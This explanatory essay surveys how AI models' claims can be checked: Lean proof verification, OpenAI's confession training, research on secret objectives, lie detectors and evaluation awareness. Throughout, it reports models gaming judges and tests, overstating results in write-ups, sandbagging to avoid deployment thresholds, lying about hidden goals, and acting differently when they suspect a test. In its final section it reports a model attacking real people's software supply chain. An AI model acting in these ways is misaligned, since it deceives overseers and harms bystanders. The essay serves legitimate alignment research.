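The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. More attempts reduce only the random errors. The remedy it describes for unreliable intermediate claims is to check them with a tool, for example by running code or looking up a document.

The result of running a program depends on the program, not on the model's prediction of it. If a model describes its code as sorting a list, a test can show that it doesn't. But tests cover only the cases someone thought of, and if the same model wrote both the code and the tests, both may reflect the same misunderstanding of the task. A chemistry handbook can likewise correct a wrong boiling point, if the handbook is right and the model finds the correct line and copies it accurately. Cai and colleagues also warn that a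 system can learn to exploit the check, for example by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job.

Proof checkers are stricter. Lean, the most popular one among mathematicians, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs.

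In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The next day it withdrew three of them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for checking proofs in Lean (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, Xena blog, 2026), but the three withdrawn ones did not.

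That fact alone is hardly evidence that proof checkers catch errors. A single error caused all three withdrawals, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so the error was likely to be in that group by chance. The better reason to trust the checked proofs is that an argument with a wrong sign wouldn't normally compile in Lean.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement is the one the mathematician meant. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. A short version in Lean looks right but lets $a$, $b$ and $c$ be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof. A formal statement that is weaker than the intended one would be harder to notice, because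 a correct proof of it will compile.

Someone therefore has to read the statement. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one manuscript gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary in the paper.

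Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the Xena post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof succeeded. The proof's success counts as evidence because a mistaken definition would often make the theorem false, and a false theorem would have no proof.

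An experiment is often the best outside check on a model's claims about its work, because most of those claims are not mathematical theorems. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI asked models to invent a new method for training AI. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a method that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The models ran their own experiments, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best result achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. Their write-ups overstated what they had found.

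These models could check their answers against measurements from their experiments, which didn't depend on the models' judgment. But anyone who read only the write-ups would have had to trust the models' account of those measurements. Epoch AI could tell that the write-ups were wrong because it made its own comparison of the new methods with the human one.

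## Admissions of error and misconduct

Epoch AI's job would have been easier if the models had admitted the shortfall in their write-ups. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to make such admissions. The model answers a user as usual and then, on request, writes a separate confession about where the answer fell short.

### A second output rewarded only for honesty

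In reinforcement learning, an answer's reward combines many qualities, such as correctness, helpfulness, style and safety. Models sometimes learn to get a high reward with answers that only look good, which researchers call reward hacking. If the same reward also covered the model's account of its own work, a model that admitted to a hack could lose the reward it gained by hacking.

OpenAI therefore rewards the confession separately. After the answer, a message from the developer asks the model for a report with three parts:

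- every instruction, stated or implied, that the answer should have followed
- a judgement on whether the answer followed each one, with reasons
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

Another model, the judge, scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps what it gained by cheating and earns more by admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the confession to an "anonymous tip line" that lets wrongdoers turn themselves in and keep the proceeds.

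OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as hacking and making up facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, so the share of faults that the model failed to confess depends on how often it broke an instruction. That share would be about 9% if the model broke an instruction in half of the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

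### Why an admission might be easier than a lie

The judge has no record of whether the answer broke an instruction. If developers had one, they could penalise the fault directly and wouldn't need a confession. A false confession can therefore fool the judge, just as a bad answer can. Barak and colleagues argue that training will still favour honesty if honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward.

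Suppose an honest confession has a chance $p$ of earning the reward and a false one has a chance $q$. Honesty pays only if

$$p > q.$$

Barak and colleagues give the example of a hard programming problem that a model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of passing by fooling the tests. The model therefore earns more reward on average by fooling them. When it then writes its confession, a false denial would also have a 50% chance of success, so an honest admission earns more reward on average if it convinces the judge more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can point to the lines of code that fool the tests, and the judge only has to check those lines instead of searching the whole program for faults.

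The argument works best for misconduct that leaves evidence. Suppose a model recommends a printer out of brand loyalty but writes only about its price. If it later admits this, it has no evidence to cite, and the judge may decide that the admission doesn't match the answer. If the judge accepts an admission 40% of the time and a denial 60% of the time, the same training teaches the model to deny. Barak and colleagues expect the most serious and deliberate misbehaviour to be the easiest to prove. That is plausible for a rigged test but less so for misconduct that the model designed to leave no trace.

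The condition also concerns only the reward during training. Once a model is in use, its developer might retrain or withdraw it because of what it confesses. A model with goals of its own could then have more reason to deny misconduct than to admit it, despite the training reward.

### A judge that couldn't count

OpenAI tested the argument with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model found ways to exploit this. In a letter from a chef trying tennis, it put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, regardless of the actual word count.

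As the model learned such tricks, the judge detected fewer of the answers that broke the rule. The same weak judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. In its confession about the chef's letter, the model wrote that it had tried to alternate the counts and had even labelled them, but that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words.

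The result supports the claim that a judge can verify an admission of a fault it couldn't find by itself. But word counts are an easy case, because anyone can find the fault by counting the words. The experiment doesn't show that the model used any memory of writing the letter. Barak and colleagues would like to know whether the model confesses more accurately about its own answers than about another model's. That comparison would test for privileged access, but they hadn't yet run it.

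Barak and colleagues later analyzed confessions from a somewhat improved version of the training, sorting them by how the model addressed a known fault. After training, the model more often named the instruction it had broken and less often wrote that it was unsure. Training made little difference when there was no fault, because the model already rarely admitted to one.

The model seemed to do worse after training on one test of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. In this test, the model learned that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer questions wrongly. After training, it more often failed to confess fully. The researchers read these confessions and found that in most of them the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to avoid the threshold.

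Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but the confessions leave out the model's reason for answering incorrectly, which is what makes the behaviour misconduct. An answer key can confirm that answers are wrong, but it can't confirm a reason such as "I did it to stay below 50%", which has the same difficulties as other self-reported reasons. The score also depends on how much a confession must include to pass. According to Wu, the judge in OpenAI's original paper checked only whether the confession suggested that the model had answered problems incorrectly, so many of these borderline confessions would presumably have passed.

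### More honest or only more thorough

Sam Marks, who leads a research group at Anthropic, questioned whether OpenAI's training had made the model more honest. The tests encouraged bad behaviour in the answer, but it was unclear whether they gave the model any reason to lie about it afterwards. The model already confessed fairly well before the training. When OpenAI examined the trained model's failed confessions, it found confusion and ambiguity but no intentional omissions. Marks guessed that the trained model had become more thorough, or generally better at writing this kind of report.

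Wu replied that the OpenAI researchers had since examined the untrained model's confessions and found no intentional omissions there either. This supports Marks's reading, because if the untrained model wasn't hiding anything on these tests, the improvement can't have come from hiding less.

Marks first suspected that the model had simply learned what the judge liked, but dropped the suggestion after Wu explained that the final tests used a different judging prompt, which asked about one specific fault. Wu also mentioned, however, that the training judge seemed to prefer longer confessions. A longer confession contains more sentences that could pass for an admission, and on some tests the trained model did confess slightly more often to things it hadn't done.

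Barak agreed that OpenAI hadn't chosen the tests to provoke dishonest confessions and that GPT-5 Thinking confessed well without training. But he saw better and more precise confessions after fairly light training, and he wanted to scale the method up to find out whether it works. Because the judge doesn't need to know the right answer, developers can ask for confessions throughout ordinary training, not just in special honesty exercises.

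Wu thought the word-count experiment was harder for Marks to explain, because the model had learned to deceive the judge yet confessed more and more. Interpreting the result requires a control model that learns the same tricks without confession training, and OpenAI hadn't trained one. Marks expected such a model to keep admitting its failures at least as often as before, while the OpenAI side expected its accuracy to stay flat. Neither side expected that learning to cheat would by itself make the model hide its cheating, so even the OpenAI side's prediction doesn't imply that confession training overcame a tendency to lie.

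Wu also argued that trying harder to find the truth comes close to being more honest. The difference hardly matters to a developer who wants to catch miscounted sentences, but it does matter if the model has something to hide, because a thorough model could write a better cover story. Marks therefore proposed testing the method in cases where an untrained model gives dishonest confessions.

### Training models that do lie

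Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) used such a setting in *Spilling the Beans*. They gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary task and a second task that it was told to keep secret. For example, while planning a day trip, it had to send the user's location to an outside email address. They then asked the model whether it had hidden goals. Before any special training, it always denied having them.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 770 short examples unrelated to secrets. In each example, the model answered a factual question, correctly in half of them, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. After this training, the model nearly always admitted having a secret objective when it had one, and claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases when it had none. When asked for details, it revealed 28% to 100% of them, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

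Most of the training's benefit disappeared when the wrong answers were already in the text and the model learned only to admit them. Li and colleagues suggest that learning to give wrong answers makes the model less truthful, so learning to admit them has more to correct. When they trained the model on the answers alone, the accuracy of its admissions fell from 99% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Marks concluded more generally that training on honest reports helps only where the model would otherwise have been dishonest.

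The other variation separated truth from belief, using very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same answer. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers trained the model to call that answer false, which was correct. Much of it returned when they trained the model to call the answer true, which was incorrect but matched what it seemed to believe. A developer who punishes a model for failing to admit mistakes it can't recognise may therefore be teaching it to make insincere admissions.

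The results are limited evidence of self-knowledge. The model could read the secret objective in its prompt, and it admitted the objective whether or not it had carried it out. A fine-tuned copy also detected secrets well when questioned about transcripts from the original GPT-4.1, although it revealed fewer details. The admissions therefore didn't have to come from the process that had produced the behaviour. Training also made the model less likely to follow the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, from 72% of the time to 61%. Since the instruction to keep the secret also came from the developer, this change may explain some of the admissions, though Li and colleagues doubt that it was the main cause.

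Wang and colleagues in Marks's group at Anthropic tested objectives that were harder to infer from the prompt. They trained a model to report its own deceptive behaviour honestly and measured its honesty in five settings unlike those in training. In three of these, they had also trained models to lie about a particular subject. Average honesty rose from 27% to 52%, so the trained models were still dishonest almost half the time. The result is stronger evidence that a model can learn to stop lying, because the lies came from training and the honesty examples didn't mention them.

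Wang and colleagues also tried to reserve a part of the output for honesty, much like OpenAI's confession. None of the special training they tried for this part worked better than making the assistant more honest in general and then asking for an honest answer. The models told the same lies there as elsewhere. Barak thought OpenAI's results gave some reason to be more hopeful, and Marks remained optimistic that someone would get the idea to work. Marks suggested asking for OpenAI's confession as an ordinary follow-up question, to see whether the special format makes any difference.

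### What a denial is worth

How much a developer can learn from a model's denial depends mainly on how often the model would deny a fault it had committed. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) give figures for an extreme case. They used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to slip certain features into its answers, such as the populations of countries in brackets, and never to admit it. The features came from the preferences of an imaginary reward system, so an outside reader wouldn't know to look for them.

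Dietz and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights that they switched on only after the model had answered. These weights made the model review its answer as an "honest persona". The last column of the table shows how a review that reports no fault should change the estimate of someone who initially thought a fault was 50% likely.

| Reviewer | Faulty answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Chance of a fault after a clean review |
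|---|---|---|---|
| The model trained to deny | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, reading the same answers | 46.1% | 98.3% | 35% |
| The model with the honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 3% |

The denial in the first row provides no evidence because the model gives it every time. The denial in the last row is strong evidence, but only because researchers had used known examples to measure how often this reviewer misses this kind of fault. A developer can infer little from that rate about other kinds of fault.

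Dietz and colleagues take the gap between the last two rows as evidence that the persona can use the model's hidden knowledge. It probably can, since some reviews named the invented preference correctly. But the knowledge may be a stored fact about what the reward system likes rather than a trace of how the model wrote the answer under review. The ordinary Llama lacked both, so the comparison can't separate them. Researchers could separate them by having the persona review answers in which another writer had planted the same features.

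The persona was also less accurate when it had to use the answering model's activations unchanged. It averaged 85% to 87%, compared with 96% when it reprocessed the answer with the new weights. This is some evidence against the idea that the best reviews relied on a record of the original process. But the restriction also kept the new weights from learning a better way to read the answer, which could explain the drop.

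Researchers can rarely measure a model's miss rate precisely, and without it an admission is much easier to use than a denial. Both may be grounded here, despite the logical difference between "I have erred" and "I never err", but an admission takes less work to check. If a model admits that it rigged a test, an engineer can inspect that test. A claim such as "I broke no rule" also covers work that nobody has examined. Suppose a task has 40 instructions and an engineer checks ten at random. If the model broke one instruction, the engineer has a 75% chance of missing it. An engineer who began by putting the probability of such a breach at 50% could lower it only to 43% after finding nothing.

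OpenAI's format makes a denial easier to check by breaking it into separate claims about each instruction. But the model writes the list of instructions itself, so it can leave one out without claiming to have followed it. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may confess honestly to what developers ask about and still not reveal what they didn't know to ask. A written chain of thought may reveal such things by chance, even though it often omits what influenced the answer. When Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring program the confession instead of the chain of thought, the program often did worse at detecting influences such as hints, though confessions helped in some cases.

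A model also can't confess to a fault it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. For such faults, a denial is only as reliable as the model's ability to check its own work. That ability can be poor. Gemma accepted most of its own wrong trivia answers, and being more honest would not have helped it recognise the errors.

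### Whether a lie detector could help

A reliable lie detector would at least show whether a denial was sincere. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four kinds of detector at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They counted a false statement as a lie only if the model believed it was false, so they needed models whose beliefs they could establish separately.

Researchers trained 13 versions of two Qwen models, each with a secret that it stated in its written reasoning but not in its replies. One version believed that every user was a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. When asked about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing, then replied that it had no information. Even someone who can't see the reasoning can tell from the translation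 that this denial is false.

The detectors had done fairly well on models prompted to lie. The researchers scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. For the three detectors based on activations or output probabilities, median scores fell from 0.81–0.85 on the prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on the trained ones. A fourth detector, a model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had confirmed the secrets by reading the same reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

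Even a perfect lie detector would miss some of what a model fails to disclose. Cooney and colleagues think developers could probably train a model to have harmful goals that it isn't aware enough of to report. If the model denied having those goals, its denial would be false but sincere. Researchers at Anthropic add that a lie detector scores only what a model asserts, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

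### When the model suspects a test

A developer can also check a denial by watching what the model does. This works only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

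Suppose, in the worst case, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves 30% of the time when it doesn't. It would then show its usual behaviour in only about four of 100 test runs. The chance that all four go well is $0.7^4$, or about 24%. If the model never suspected a test, the chance of 100 clean runs would be almost zero. A clean record could therefore be quite weak evidence of good behaviour, even when it looks overwhelming.

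The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is like this, because a model can consider the possibility of a test, dismiss it, and act as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure that is more directly about behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states and judged that, in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether the suspicion makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

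During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

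The model's answers to direct questions were therefore a poor guide to what it would do, even when they showed that it could recognise the harm. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated. A developer who dismissed the behaviour for that reason would be relying on the model's own justification for it.
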